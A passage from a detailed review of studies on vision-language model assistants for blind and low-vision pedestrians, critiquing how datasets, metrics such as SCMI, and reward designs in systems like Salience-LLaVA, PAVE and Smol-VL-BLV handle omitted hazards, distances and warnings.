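Kim and colleagues, a team led from KAIST in South Korea, asked blind and low-vision people to rate VLM-written descriptions. Their dataset, VL-GuideData (separate from GuideDog), pairs 1,152 photographs with requests for help with tasks such as crossing the street or entering a particular shop. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the requests, and 24 sighted people removed the unnatural ones.

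Six people took part in the first round, in interviews of an hour to an hour and a half. They rated how afraid a description would make them, whether they could act on it, whether it was sufficient and concise, and how good it was overall. They generally found the descriptions reassuring and usable, but disliked the presentation and wanted a brief overview followed by details. GPT-4o mini often added warnings such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which applies to almost any street and so does not help anyone decide where to step. Participants preferred directions and distances in metres or steps to such warnings.

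Four people took part in the second round, including two from the first. They worked online with screen readers. They preferred descriptions that followed a new template and text that a person had corrected, although they did not know which text had been corrected. They disagreed about how much detail to include.

The eight participants were too few to represent blind walkers in general, and seven were men. Most had severe or total vision loss, so they could tell whether a message was clear but could hardly check it against the photograph. They could therefore have given a high rating to a well-organised description that left out a bollard.

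The template has a sentence about the scene, a sentence about obstacles, and up to three sentences of instructions. The prompt behind it limited the models to mentioning one or two obstacles but didn't specify which. In one of the examples that the models were meant to imitate, the original version mentions a signpost two to three steps away, a parked car ten steps ahead, and other cars that may be leaving a building on the right. The rewritten version keeps the signpost but omits its distance and all the cars.

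Concrete directions can also be wrong. In a sample that Kim and colleagues present as safer than the original, the user is told to "turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although ten o'clock is to the left. The same sample places a building 15 to 20 m away but gives the user 8 to 10 steps to reach its entrance, or at most 7 m at 0.7 m per step.

### Why sighted people scored the larger dataset

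Kim and colleagues say that safety and the difficulty of recruiting enough participants kept them from collecting the whole dataset from blind people. Checking a direction or distance against a photograph also requires sight. They therefore had 25 sighted annotators score 2,112 descriptions, with two or three annotators for each. Sighted people cannot judge how frightening a message would be to a blind person, so the team replaced the ratings for fear and actionability with ratings for direction, distance, safety and invented content.

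The change made accuracy measurable, but a sighted annotator, who takes in a scene at a glance, may not realise that a kerb needs mentioning, or which obstacles a cane would find and which it would miss. Kim and colleagues suggest that later evaluators allow for differences between cane and guide dog users.

The scores cannot show how often the models left out nearby hazards. On the safety scale, annotators judge whether the actions in a description are safe. They could mark down an instruction that leads into an unmentioned post, but they are not asked whether the description omits a hazard. An omitted hazard would also lower the sufficiency score, but so would a missing turn or missing details about the destination.

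The annotators' ratings suggest that the descriptions lacked needed information. Annotators often disagreed that a description was sufficient, and sufficiency correlated most strongly with the overall rating, at 0.85. The models also struggled to give precise directions and distances.

The training set was even further removed from blind users' judgments. The team had GPT-4o mini score about 1,570 examples, then used them to fine-tune an automatic evaluator, VL-Guide-S. If GPT-4o mini failed to notice an omitted obstacle or misjudged a distance, the evaluator could learn the same error.

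### Two weeks with VisionPal

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an iPhone app called VisionPal to use in daily life for two weeks. Users took a photograph, received a description from GPT-4o and could then ask questions. All the participants had used similar apps before. They made 551 diary entries between October and December 2024.

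The researchers prompted the model to limit its first description to one sentence and leave out anything that might be obvious to a blind person. They kept it short to encourage questions, and participants asked at least one in 68% of entries.

About 92% of the first descriptions contained no invented details. That figure does not measure omissions, because the researchers deducted marks only for details that the photograph did not support. An accurate description of a parked bus would get full marks even if it left out a bollard right in front of the camera.

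Answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues judged that the photographs contained enough information to answer 549 of the questions.

| Result | Share of the 549 questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Partly correct (incomplete, but nothing false) | 6.4% |
| Partly incorrect | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | 14.4% |
| Model declined to answer | 10.8% |
| Question ignored or app failed | 3.9% |

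The study's closest measure of omissions is its count of partly correct answers, about 35. But in each case the user already knew what to ask about. Participants typically asked follow-up questions to get a less noticeable detail or the exact wording of some text, whereas a walker who does not know there is a post ahead has no reason to ask about it.

When participants asked where something was, 31.8% of the app's answers were wrong or partly wrong. This is worrying for navigation, but it is not an error rate for walking, because about two-thirds of the use was in living spaces and only about 10% was in transit. The researchers had also told participants not to make critical decisions based on the app alone.

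Participants nevertheless rated the app well, at 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries gave one of the two lowest trust ratings. Low satisfaction often followed an error the participant noticed. One person gave the lowest score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Errors that nobody noticed would not have lowered the ratings this way, so high satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant mentions the right things.

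### Be My AI in the lab and at home

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied Be My AI, a commercial assistant in the Be My Eyes app that describes photographs. Eleven blind people completed five tasks in a lab at the University of Maryland, then used the app in daily life for ten days and kept diaries of that use. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

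*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026), an October 2026 press article about the study, highlighted the app's lengthy answers. In a typical diary interaction, the app produced 160 words and the user 10. When a participant asked nothing further, the response averaged 85 words, which takes 34 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute, although many people set their screen readers to speak faster. Users could not attach a question to the first photograph, so they had to get through a general description before asking for what they needed. More than half of the participants considered this a critical limitation.

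In one lab task, participants used the app to find an exit door. One asked for less detail and added, "just tell me what is very close to me". A walking aid should already give nearby objects priority. Another participant told the app its answer was helpful, even though she had not managed to find the door from its responses alone. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing, which is also a reason for caution about approval ratings in the other studies.

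The app generally avoided estimating distances and gave objects' positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which did not suit people who could not see it. Participants preferred positions relative to their own body, their hand or a familiar landmark, and one wanted distances in steps.

Describing where an object appears in the camera frame would be especially unhelpful to a walker. "Top left" might mean a branch at head height or a bin far down the pavement. To turn that phrase into a direction, the walker would need to know where the camera pointed and how wide its view was. One participant avoided this problem by telling the app that she was blind and could not see the frame. The app then described the objects around the one she was looking for.

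Participants also wanted to hear about nearby hazards they had not asked about. Most of their examples involved reaching for things. In the lab, one person was already worried about spilling something, so she knew to ask whether there were cups of liquid near a soup packet.

Users don't always adapt the app to the situation. Participants used prompting techniques to tailor its answers in 55% of interactions in familiar places and 34% in unfamiliar ones. The default message may therefore matter most where users know least about the obstacles.

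Most of the diary interactions took place indoors (81%), in familiar surroundings (88%) and without time pressure (85%). The researchers classified interactions by context, type of question and prompting technique, so their classification does not show how many obstacles were missed. About 79% of the interactions were short exchanges that users reported as successful. Some of these reports may have been mistaken, because a few participants accepted wrong readings of things they could not easily check, such as microwave controls.

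### Live video

Live video should suit walking better, since the user does not have to stop and take a photograph. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's version in person in nine everyday scenarios with eight people aged 18 to 72, six of them blind and two with low vision.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, summarising this line of work, write that live assistants based on GPT-4o handled simple questions about static scenes well but failed in dynamic settings where users wanted spatial guidance. A walking aid most needs to give such guidance in dynamic settings, because the position of every obstacle relative to the walker changes with each step. The test involved eight people and nine scenarios, which was enough to reveal kinds of failure but too few to measure how often they occur on a street.

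OpenAI released the live video feature in December 2024, so the results may understate what current assistants can do. Google now offers Guided Vision, an Android feature that describes what the camera sees for blind and low-vision users, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). Warning users takes more than continuous description, because the model also has to choose when to speak and which object to mention first.

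### Questions that the picture cannot answer

An assistant sometimes needs to say that it cannot tell. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that call for this response in its tests. It began with a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment, 87% of whom used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. A common complaint was that answers were hard to verify. Some respondents wrote that AI often fails to recognise hazards, and others that it mistakes shadows for obstacles. The survey collected experiences, so it does not show how often either error happens.

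The researchers then tested 12 openly available models, according to the paper, or 13, according to a later press article. The tests covered captions, questions about photographs, braille, and objects and questions in videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 75.6% on 500 English questions about photographs taken by visually impaired people. The two best models had been trained on data from the same collection as these questions. Qwen2-VL, from the model family that WalkVLM-LR is based on, scored 61.9%.

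Some of the video questions had no answer in the footage. In one example, the model was asked what was written on a parcel and answered "Amazon", though the correct response was that the video did not show enough to tell.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, describes this as a general pattern in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026). "The most difficult questions receive the most confident answers," he says, even when the material is insufficient, but he does not say how often this happens. The article also notes that the tests did not cover real-time navigation, and the models are older than the best ones available now.

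A walking aid may not be able to answer "Is the path clear?" from a single frame. A level camera at chest height can miss the nearest two metres of ground. If the frame shows no obstacles, it supports only the answer that none are visible beyond that distance, because an unqualified "yes" would also cover ground the camera didn't capture.

### Why an omission is hard to catch

A false statement gives a blind user something to check. If an assistant reports a box at twelve o'clock and the user's cane touches nothing there, the user knows the message was wrong. One participant in the Maryland study knew the app had misread the expiry date on a bag of salad because the salad could not have been that old.

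When an assistant leaves out a hazard, the user has no statement to check. For example, the assistant may correctly mention a car on the left but omit a post ahead. The user would have to suspect that something was missing, then search for it with a cane or ask another question. A cane would often find the post, but not a branch at head height.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a user's trust in an assistant. If the assistant fails to mention 20 obstacles during a month of walks and the user touches only two of them, the user will know about those two mistakes but not the other 18.

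How much should a walker conclude from silence? Let p be the chance that there is an obstacle in the path, r the system's recall, and s its specificity. If the system does not mention an obstacle, the chance that there is one anyway is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s].

In the risk-map study by Valls and colleagues, Qwen-VL had a recall of 0.533 and a specificity of 0.701 on obstacles. If 10% of views contained an obstacle, a view with no warning would still have a 6.9% chance of containing one. A walker who took silence to mean the path was clear would be wrong about one time in 15. If recall and specificity were both 0.95, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

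Those figures come from yes/no questions about photographs, so they are only a rough guide to how well spoken reminders would work. They still show that when a system with moderate recall gives no warning, a person should walk almost as carefully as they would without it.

### How "continue straight" sounds like clearance

WalkVLM-LR's night-time reminder mentioned a car and a bicycle on either side, then included advice to continue straight.

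A listener could easily take this to mean that the way ahead was clear, because people normally assume that someone who lists obstacles and then recommends a direction has checked that direction. Mentioning the car and the bicycle strengthens the assumption by suggesting that the system looked at both sides and chose the gap between them. But the model can produce the sentence without checking anything, and its output contains no separate confirmation that the path is free of obstacles.

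The advice to "continue straight" may also lead a cautious person to keep walking at the same speed. If they had heard only about the car and the bicycle, they might have slowed down and checked the middle with the cane.

None of the studies described here measured how blind walkers interpret the phrase. The Maryland study provides some related evidence. Its participants tended to continue long conversations when reassuring or seemingly accurate responses suggested they were making progress. One of them went through ten rounds with the app to find salad dressing in her fridge and said she "knew that the app was correct". She did find it, but on a street, the same persistence could lead someone into an obstacle the app had never mentioned.

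Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that users may take specific, long and human-like answers as signs of reliability. This is a risk with the concrete directions preferred in Kim and colleagues' study. "Bicycle at two o'clock, five steps" is more useful than "watch out for bicycles", but it also implies that the system has measured the distance. If the distance is a guess, the precision could make people trust the message more than they should.

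A more careful message would separate the observation from the advice. When the system cannot establish that the route is clear, it could give the positions of the car and the bicycle and warn that the path between them may not be clear. Users would probably ignore that warning if it came with every message, so developers would need to reserve it for when the system's uncertainty is unusually high.

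### What the makers promise

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues quote Be My AI's terms of service, which state that the app is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid", so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed walking aid. WalkVLM-LR's developers, however, built it to guide people while they walk.

People ask spatial questions despite the warning. In the diaries, 9.6% of interactions included a question about where an object was or how to orient oneself. Many of these were about things like a food box on a shelf, so not all were attempts to navigate. But a user who finds a door in a photograph could easily walk towards it next, and would not encounter the warning at that moment because it is in the terms of service. The app could repeat the warning when someone asks for a route, or decline to say that a path is clear.

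Commercial products may also fail to prioritise hazard warnings. A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems do not interrupt with priority hazard warnings or indicate how reliable each output is, according to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). The review proposes a framework that adapts the device's behaviour to the task.

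A hazard interrupt would stop whatever the device is saying and announce a danger. Without one, if an obstacle came into view ten seconds into an 85-word description, the warning would have to wait another 24 seconds for the description to end. A person walking at 1 m/s would cover 24 m in that time. A reliability cue could be a short sound or phrase that marks an uncertain answer.

The finding concerns missing features, so it does not show how often these products fail to report a hazard. Some assistants only describe photographs on request, so they cannot monitor the path continuously. Interrupting the user with a warning would also require a working hazard detector, because the system cannot warn about a post it does not recognise.

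Users also depend on companies to keep supporting their products. *Envision to end operations and stop product development* (Combs, 2026) reported in October that Envision, which makes an app and smart glasses for visually impaired people, would close unless it found a partner.

### Injuries

There appears to be no public record of a blind person being injured because a VLM assistant failed to mention a nearby hazard. The failure in WalkVLM-LR's night scene occurred on a test image, and nobody walked into an obstacle because of it.

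The studies of everyday use are weak evidence of safety because they were small and mostly took place indoors. VisionPal's participants used it in transit roughly 50 times. Even if none of those uses led to an injury, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as 6% per use. The participants had also been told not to rely on it for critical decisions.

Injuries could also be hard to trace to an assistant's error. Someone who walks into a branch may know that the assistant gave no warning but not whether the branch was in the camera's view. Unless the device saved the picture and the message, nobody could tell afterwards whether the model had missed the branch or mentioned something else instead. The 2009 accident survey predates these assistants, so a new survey would need to ask whether an assistant was running at the time of an accident and what it told the user.

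## Training models to mention important things first: Salience-LLaVA and PAVE

A walking aid that mentions the most important object first gives the walker more time to react, provided it picks the right object. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways. Salience-LLaVA orders objects by visual salience, or how strongly they draw the eye. PAVE answers blind people's questions according to criteria that include distance and safety.

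### From eye movements to captions

In *Focus Where It Counts*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built Salience-LLaVA for people with low vision, starting from LLaVA, an openly available VLM. They argue that ordinary models describe a scene without regard to what the user needs to hear first. Their method has five steps.

1. QAGNet, a neural network trained on records of where people look in photographs, finds the objects in a picture and estimates how salient each one is.
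2. Software discards objects that QAGNet is unsure about and ranks the rest from most to least salient.
3. A second VLM, Janus-Pro-7B, receives the picture and the ranked list, and writes a caption that describes the objects in that order.
4. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA on these captions.
5. QAGNet also examines each picture that LLaVA describes. A small added network converts QAGNet's features into a suitable form, and the language model receives them together with LLaVA's usual image features.

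The captions make up three datasets. Salience COCO has 8,295 pictures, Salience Flickr has 8,725, and Salience VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by visually impaired people, has 1,045. Because clutter is especially hard for people with low vision, Liang and colleagues kept only pictures with at least two broad categories of object, which would exclude a photograph of a single bollard on an empty pavement.

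Salience COCO can't rank some hazards because it covers only objects already labelled in COCO. COCO is the largest source of labelled objects that Liang and colleagues use, and its 80 object types include benches and fire hydrants but not steps, bollards or kerbs. Liang and colleagues give uneven kerbs as an example of what existing models miss.

QAGNet produces the order that the captions follow, and it also supplies features to Salience-LLaVA, which has to reproduce that order. A high score therefore shows mainly that Salience-LLaVA has learned QAGNet's ranking. How useful that is to a walker depends on how good the ranking is.

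### The order score, worked on a street crossing

To measure order, the researchers introduced the Salience Coherent Match Index (SCMI):

SCMI = length of the longest match in the correct order / number of objects in the reference list

The match can skip words but must keep their order. In the paper's example, a human annotator ranked the objects at a street crossing as crosswalk, traffic light, people, then bicycle. The table shows what different captions would score.

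| Objects mentioned, in order | SCMI |
|---|---|
| crosswalk, traffic light, people, bicycle | 1.00 |
| crosswalk, traffic light, people | 0.75 |
| traffic light, people, bicycle | 0.75 |
| traffic light, people, bicycle, crosswalk | 0.75 |
| bicycle, people, traffic light, crosswalk | 0.25 |

Omitting the most important of the four objects lowers the score by 1/4, the same as omitting the least important. Mentioning the crosswalk last lowers the score as much as leaving it out. Objects that are not on the list don't lower the score, so a caption could describe six shopfronts before the crosswalk and still score 1.00.

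Giving the objects weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fix the first problem. A caption without the crosswalk would then score 0.6, and one without the bicycle would score 0.9.

In the published example chosen to show its advantage, Salience-LLaVA scores no higher on SCMI than the original LLaVA. The original model's caption mentions people first, then the crosswalk, the traffic light, people again and finally a bicycle. It scores 0.75 if only the first mention of each object counts. But SCMI as defined compares the reference with all the words in the caption, so the second mention of people completes the sequence and raises the score to 1.00. Salience-LLaVA's caption mentions the crosswalk, the traffic light and people in the right order, then "cyclists", which does not match "bicycle", so it scores 0.75.

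A looser version, Wu-Palmer SCMI, accepts words with closely related meanings. It would probably not help here, because a cyclist is a person and a bicycle is a vehicle.

The captions also differ on what the traffic light means, which matters far more than the order of details. LLaVA describes the traffic light as green and concludes that pedestrians have the right of way. Salience-LLaVA describes it as green for cross traffic and warns that vehicles may still be moving through. Someone deciding whether to step off the kerb needs to know which is true, but SCMI does not measure this difference.

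### Scores on the three datasets

| Model | Salience COCO | Salience Flickr | Salience VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience-LLaVA | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned on the new captions | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| WalkVLM | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6, prompted with two examples | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA, unmodified | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Salience-LLaVA has the highest SCMI on all three datasets, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of its improvement over the unmodified model. On Salience COCO, fine-tuning on the reordered captions added 0.15 and the salience features added another 0.09. On Salience Flickr, the gains were 0.35 and 0.06.

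Liang and colleagues conclude from Qwen3.6's lower scores that prompting alone does not reliably produce the right order. However, their prompt asked for objects from most to least important, while the reference lists rank them by how much they attract the eye. If Qwen3.6 followed the instruction and put a dangerous but inconspicuous object first, its score would drop. The two worked examples it was given would have shown the intended ranking only roughly.

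When the researchers replaced QAGNet with two other salience networks, SCMI fell to 0.57 on Salience COCO and to about 0.70 on Salience Flickr. They interpret this as evidence that QAGNet follows human priorities more closely. A simpler explanation is that QAGNet generated the reference answers used for scoring. On Salience Flickr, the models with the other networks did worse than fine-tuned LLaVA, which had no salience network.

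On Salience COCO, the unmodified LLaVA scores 0.36 on SCMI but only 0.28 on Wu-Palmer SCMI, the looser score. Wu-Palmer SCMI should be at least as high as SCMI, because accepting more words as matches can lengthen the longest match but never shorten it. Either the two scores were calculated differently or the table contains an error, so small differences in Wu-Palmer SCMI deserve little weight.

### What draws the eye and what trips a walker

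QAGNet's ranking comes from eight people looking at photographs on a screen. In *Advancing Saliency Ranking with Human Fixations*, Deng, Song and colleagues showed them each picture for three seconds, with no task beyond looking, and tracked their eyes. The researchers ranked the objects in each picture by how many fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) landed on them. People were the most salient category.

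The participants in that experiment weren't walking, and where people look on a screen is a poor guide to where they look while walking. Foulsham and Kingstone, in *Are fixations in static natural scenes a useful predictor of attention*, took 567 still frames from recordings of six people walking across a university campus and showed them to 29 others. The viewers' fixations predicted where the walkers had looked no better than a model that assumed people tend to look at the centre of the picture.

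Evidence is mixed on whether people look at more distant things on a screen than they do when walking. Foulsham, Walker and Kingstone (2011), in *The where, what and when of gaze allocation in the lab*, compared where people looked during a walk with where people looked when watching video of it. The walkers spent more time looking at the path, which supports the worry that people viewing a screen neglect the ground. But the video viewers looked more often at pedestrians close to the camera, so screen viewing doesn't always favour distant things. *Gaze Behavior During Navigation and Visual Search of an Open-World Virtual Environment* cites the same research group as finding that video viewers look farther away than walkers do. In that paper's own virtual environment, people looked about 40 m ahead on average. The paper suggests that people may look too little at near obstacles when they cannot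 trip over them.

Eye tracking on real walks would be a better source of rankings, but where people look depends on the terrain. In *Gaze and gait dynamics are shaped by terrain type during urban walking*, people mostly looked ahead on flat ground and cobblestones, while on a dirt path they divided their gaze more evenly between the view ahead and the ground. A sighted walker may also avoid a bollard without looking straight at it, so counting fixations would rank the bollard last.

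For someone with low vision, less salient objects can even be the more dangerous ones. *Validating a model of architectural hazard visibility with low-vision observers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that steps and posts put these pedestrians at risk when they are hard to see. A person with some sight may notice a bright bus unaided but miss a grey step against grey paving. An aid that names the most salient objects first would begin with what this person is most likely to have seen already. For someone with no sight, an object's salience does not affect the risk of walking into it.

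Liang and colleagues present an example in which QAGNet ranks the traffic light first at an intersection as evidence that it adapts to context. The caption mentions the evening setting and the traffic light before a car in the foreground that is heading towards the viewer. The light matters to someone about to cross, but the car is more urgent if the person is already in the road.

If Li and colleagues were right about why WalkVLM-LR failed in the night scene, training a model to mention eye-catching objects first could cause the same failure. No experiment has tested this, because Liang and colleagues did not sort their results by distance or danger.

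Research on retinal implants offers a rough comparison between salience and other ways of choosing what to highlight. In *Deep Learning-Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision*, Han, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated the coarse vision of an implant and asked 45 sighted students whether short outdoor videos contained people or cars. They measured performance with d′, which is 0 at chance level and rises as people get better at telling the two kinds of scene apart.

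| What the simulated implant highlighted | d′ |
|---|---|
| Outlines of recognised objects | 1.13 |
| Objects, salience and depth combined | 1.01 |
| Estimated depth | 0.29 |
| Salience | 0.07 |

Salience did worst, though the task favoured object outlines because the software drew them around people and vehicles. The salience model often picked out patches of high contrast, including shadows, which would be a serious weakness on a sunny pavement. Depth did little better. The depth model, which had to estimate distance from ordinary pictures, often failed to highlight nearby obstacles. According to *A systematic review of extended reality (XR) for understanding and augmenting vision*, another team measured depth with a stereo camera, and this highlighted hazards in the path better than the other methods they tried.

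The weakness in Salience-LLaVA's ranking would be fairly easy to fix, because Janus-Pro writes captions in whatever order it is given. Researchers could rank objects by how soon the walker will reach them instead of by salience, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. They would need pictures with known distances and labels for low obstacles.

### The check with four low-vision participants

Liang and colleagues asked people with low vision whether the ranking matched their priorities. They recruited four men aged 38 to 73 and showed each man 30 pictures from the datasets. The men chose the three most salient objects in each picture and ranked them by perceived importance. Cohen's kappa between their choices and the software's was 0.70.

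That is good agreement, and it is evidence that the salience ranking is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the ranking suits walking. Each picture came with a description written by GPT-5 and a list of candidate objects. The order in which the description mentioned the objects may have influenced the ranking. The list also limited the choices, so if the software had missed a kerb, the participants may have had no way to select it, and the omission would not have lowered the kappa.

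The participants judged what mattered in pictures, many of which show everyday scenes such as kitchens and living rooms. They might have ranked the objects differently if asked what they would hit by walking forward. All four could see well enough to explore the pictures, so the check is weak evidence of what people with no sight would prioritize. Only one person judged each picture, so agreement between participants is unknown.

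A more direct check would use street pictures, leave out the generated description, and let people add objects to the list. Blind people could take part if a sighted person went through the objects in random order and described where each one was.

### Low light and smart glasses

Liang and colleagues picked out 50 dark pictures from each dataset. SCMI fell from 0.60 on the full test set to 0.53 on the dark pictures for Salience COCO, from 0.79 to 0.75 for Salience Flickr, and from 0.71 to 0.63 for Salience VizWiz. The wording was less affected, and on Salience COCO the share of the caption's words that also appeared in the reference stayed at 0.52.

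The researchers attribute the decline mainly to QAGNet misjudging salience in poor light. But QAGNet also ranked the objects for the reference captions, using the same dark pictures, so some of its mistakes would appear in both the caption and the reference without lowering the score. For example, an unlit obstacle that QAGNet failed to find would be missing from both. The test therefore can't show whether Salience-LLaVA would have reported the obstacles in WalkVLM-LR's night scene. The dark pictures also differ from the rest in content, and 50 is a small sample, so darkness may not explain the whole decline.

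For the smart-glasses trial, the researchers attached a thumb-sized camera board to a pair of glasses. The board sends pictures to a server, which runs the model and returns a spoken description. Salience-LLaVA scored 0.14 on SCMI, compared with 0.07 for the unmodified LLaVA. The reference list has four objects, so a score of 0.14 means the model matched about half an object per picture on average.

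Liang and colleagues blame the camera's low resolution, which led the model to use general words such as "vehicle" where the reference had "car". The looser score, which allows for such differences, was 0.56 for Salience-LLaVA and 0.20 for LLaVA. A walker would hardly mind hearing "vehicle", so the looser score is probably fairer here, despite the anomaly in the other results.

Two participants also looked at pictures from the glasses, taken indoors and at street crossings, and named the three most important objects in each. Their choices agreed fairly well with the first three objects mentioned in the audio (kappa 0.62). This test only compared lists, so it does not show whether the audio helped anyone avoid an obstacle. The system also gives no descriptions if the walker loses the network connection.

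### Six criteria for a useful answer

*PAVE* takes its priorities from research with blind and low-vision people instead of from eye movements. Its developers, a team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), started with EgoBlind, a collection of first-person videos from blind people's daily lives with questions about them. They rewrote the answers according to six criteria adapted from the work of Kim and colleagues on VL-GuideData:

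- accurate direction
- accurate depth, meaning distance from the user
- safe instructions that the user can act on
- no invented details
- enough information
- no unnecessary words

GPT-4o-mini scored each original answer out of 100 after seeing frames from the video. Answers that scored at least 85 stayed unchanged. Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote the others, and four people checked every result against the video. The new dataset, PA-EgoQA, has 4,762 questions about 1,302 clips.

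Some of the changes matter for safety. The original answer to "Is it clear to cross the street now?" was "Yes." The new answer is no, and it mentions a three-wheeled vehicle moving on the right and a car parked directly ahead. For a user facing street barriers, the original answer was to move the cane left and right, while the new one is to step left and pass a line of stone bollards on the right. When a user asks whether anything is on the floor and the camera points at the ceiling, the new answer is that the floor is out of view.

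Distance gets less attention than the criteria suggest. None of the 12 rewritten answers published as examples gives a distance in metres or steps. They use phrases such as "directly ahead", which could describe a car 2 m or 20 m away.

### Correctness before quality

PAVE trains a model in two stages. The model first learns from the rewritten answers. It then practises with a version of GRPO, producing eight answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scores each answer:

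R = 2C + S/5

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. S is a quality score from 0 to 5 based on the six criteria. Even a well-phrased wrong answer can earn at most 1, while any correct answer earns at least 2. WalkVLM-LR's rewards, by contrast, include no separate test of whether a reminder is true.

The second stage keeps a group of eight answers only if some are right and others wrong, or if all are right but their quality scores differ by at least 2. Discarding groups in which every answer is wrong prevents training from reinforcing the best-phrased mistake. But the model then learns nothing at this stage from hazards it misses all eight times, which may be the ones it most needs to practice on.

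PAVE also gives the model different instructions depending on the first word of the question. Questions that start with "How" or "Where" get instructions about positions and steps, those that start with "What" get instructions about identifying things, and all others get instructions about making a decision. The table shows how accuracy on 1,091 test questions changed as the developers added each part.

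| Model | Original answers | Rewritten answers | New instructions added | Reward stage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 55.64% | 62.88% | 66.09% | 67.00% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.07% | 59.49% | 63.06% | 63.79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.15% | 54.81% | 55.27% | 55.64% |

The developers report gains of 4.12, 4.30 and 0.83 points from the second column to the last. Most of the improvement comes from the new instructions. The reward stage added less than one point to each model, or between 4 and 10 more correct answers out of 1,091, which could easily be chance. Rewriting the answers helped more, but the test used the rewritten answers as its references, which favours models trained on them.

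Accuracy on safety questions rose for all three models. InternVL2.5-8B improved the most, from 69.39% to 75.10%. On navigation questions, two models improved, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 54.73% to 50.68%. The models answered 27% to 31% of all questions correctly without seeing any video, presumably because many questions need only a yes or no.

GPT-4o-mini screened the original answers, scored the practice answers and marked the test, so its judgement affects the whole project. In one published case, a user asked whether the way to an escalator was clear while a pedestrian stood directly ahead. PAVE answered "No." and received the full 5 for quality. The answer is correct and much safer than the "yes" that most other models gave, but it doesn't tell the user that the obstacle is a person or where that person is standing. Training that gives this answer full marks doesn't reward adding either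 detail.

The answers are short, which suits speech. InternVL2.5-8B's average fell from 10.4 tokens to 6.4. Depending on the model, an answer took 2.5 to 6.9 seconds, in which time a person walking at 1 m/s would cover 2.5 to 6.9 metres. The developers also show a case in which every model they tested missed a hazard because of motion blur, which is common in video filmed while walking.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

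All of PAVE's results concern questions, so, like the depth tests, they don't show whether the model would warn someone who hadn't asked.

The training could even discourage such warnings. The developers aim for "minimum sufficient assistance", meaning that an answer should contain what the stated task requires and little else. If a user walking towards an open hole asks what a shop sign says, the shop's name alone would be a correct, sufficient and concise answer. The safety criterion might favour mentioning the hole, but nothing published shows whether it would outweigh the preference for brevity. The developers could test this by pairing harmless questions with clips that contain a near hazard and counting how often the model mentions the hazard.

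Smol-VL-BLV, the small model by Choudhary and colleagues, comes closer to an unprompted warning because it describes a scene without waiting for a question. It learned from captions by a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, which was told to put safety-critical content first. During GRPO, Smol-VL-BLV's reward rose by 0.40 if both its description and the reference contained the word "caution". The reward fell by 0.30 if only the reference contained the word, and by 0.10 if only the model's description did.

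These numbers make a missed warning costlier than a false alarm. If p is the chance that the reference contains "caution", using the word pays off when

0.40p − 0.10(1 − p) > −0.30p,

which simplifies to p > 1/8. A model following this reward would issue a warning even if it thought there was only a 13% chance that one was due. That is a sensible direction for a safety system to lean, but the reward checks only for the word. "Caution, car on the left" earns the full 0.40 even if the reference warns of a step straight ahead.

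Twenty sighted raters watched five demonstration videos of the model and scored it on five qualities. The accuracy of its warnings received the lowest score, 3.5 out of 5.

The final step, a brief round of fine-tuning on 50 selected captions, seems to have added more navigational content than GRPO, which Choudhary and colleagues credit for the gains. GRPO raised average coverage of navigation terms from 37% to 45%, and the final step raised it to 73%. The final step also raised the share of descriptions that mention a distance from 22% to 100%. In the published examples, though, the model places most objects "approximately 1 meter" ahead, including a television, a door and a wall in the same room. Gemma estimated the distances in the training captions from the pictures, and they were not checked against a sensor. If a model gives nearly everything the same distance, a walker cannot use those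 distances to tell which object is nearest.

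## Measuring distance directly: hazard alerts, phone sensors and collision warnings

Developers can use measured distances instead of estimates like those behind Smol-VL-BLV's captions, either when they train the model or while the person walks. A model trained on exact distances still has to estimate the distance in each new picture, but a sensor on the body measures it each time.

One participant in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of visually impaired people who use AI assistants, said that Be My AI can identify obstacles "that are a little far away" but may miss hazards close by.

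### Training on distances from a simulated street

*MLLM-based Dataset Construction for Hazard-aware Guidance for the Visually Impaired* (Zhu, Kastner and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper led from Nagoya University, introduces a dataset of about 4,000 street pictures. About 27% are photographs, and the rest are scenes from the Unity game engine, where a script recorded each hazard's type, position and exact distance.

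The team used Unity mainly because photographs of the worst hazards are scarce. About 34 of the photographs (3.1%) show objects hanging at head or chest height, and about 67 (6.1%) show open manholes and pits. Unity added roughly 730 more pictures of hanging objects and 820 more of manholes and pits.

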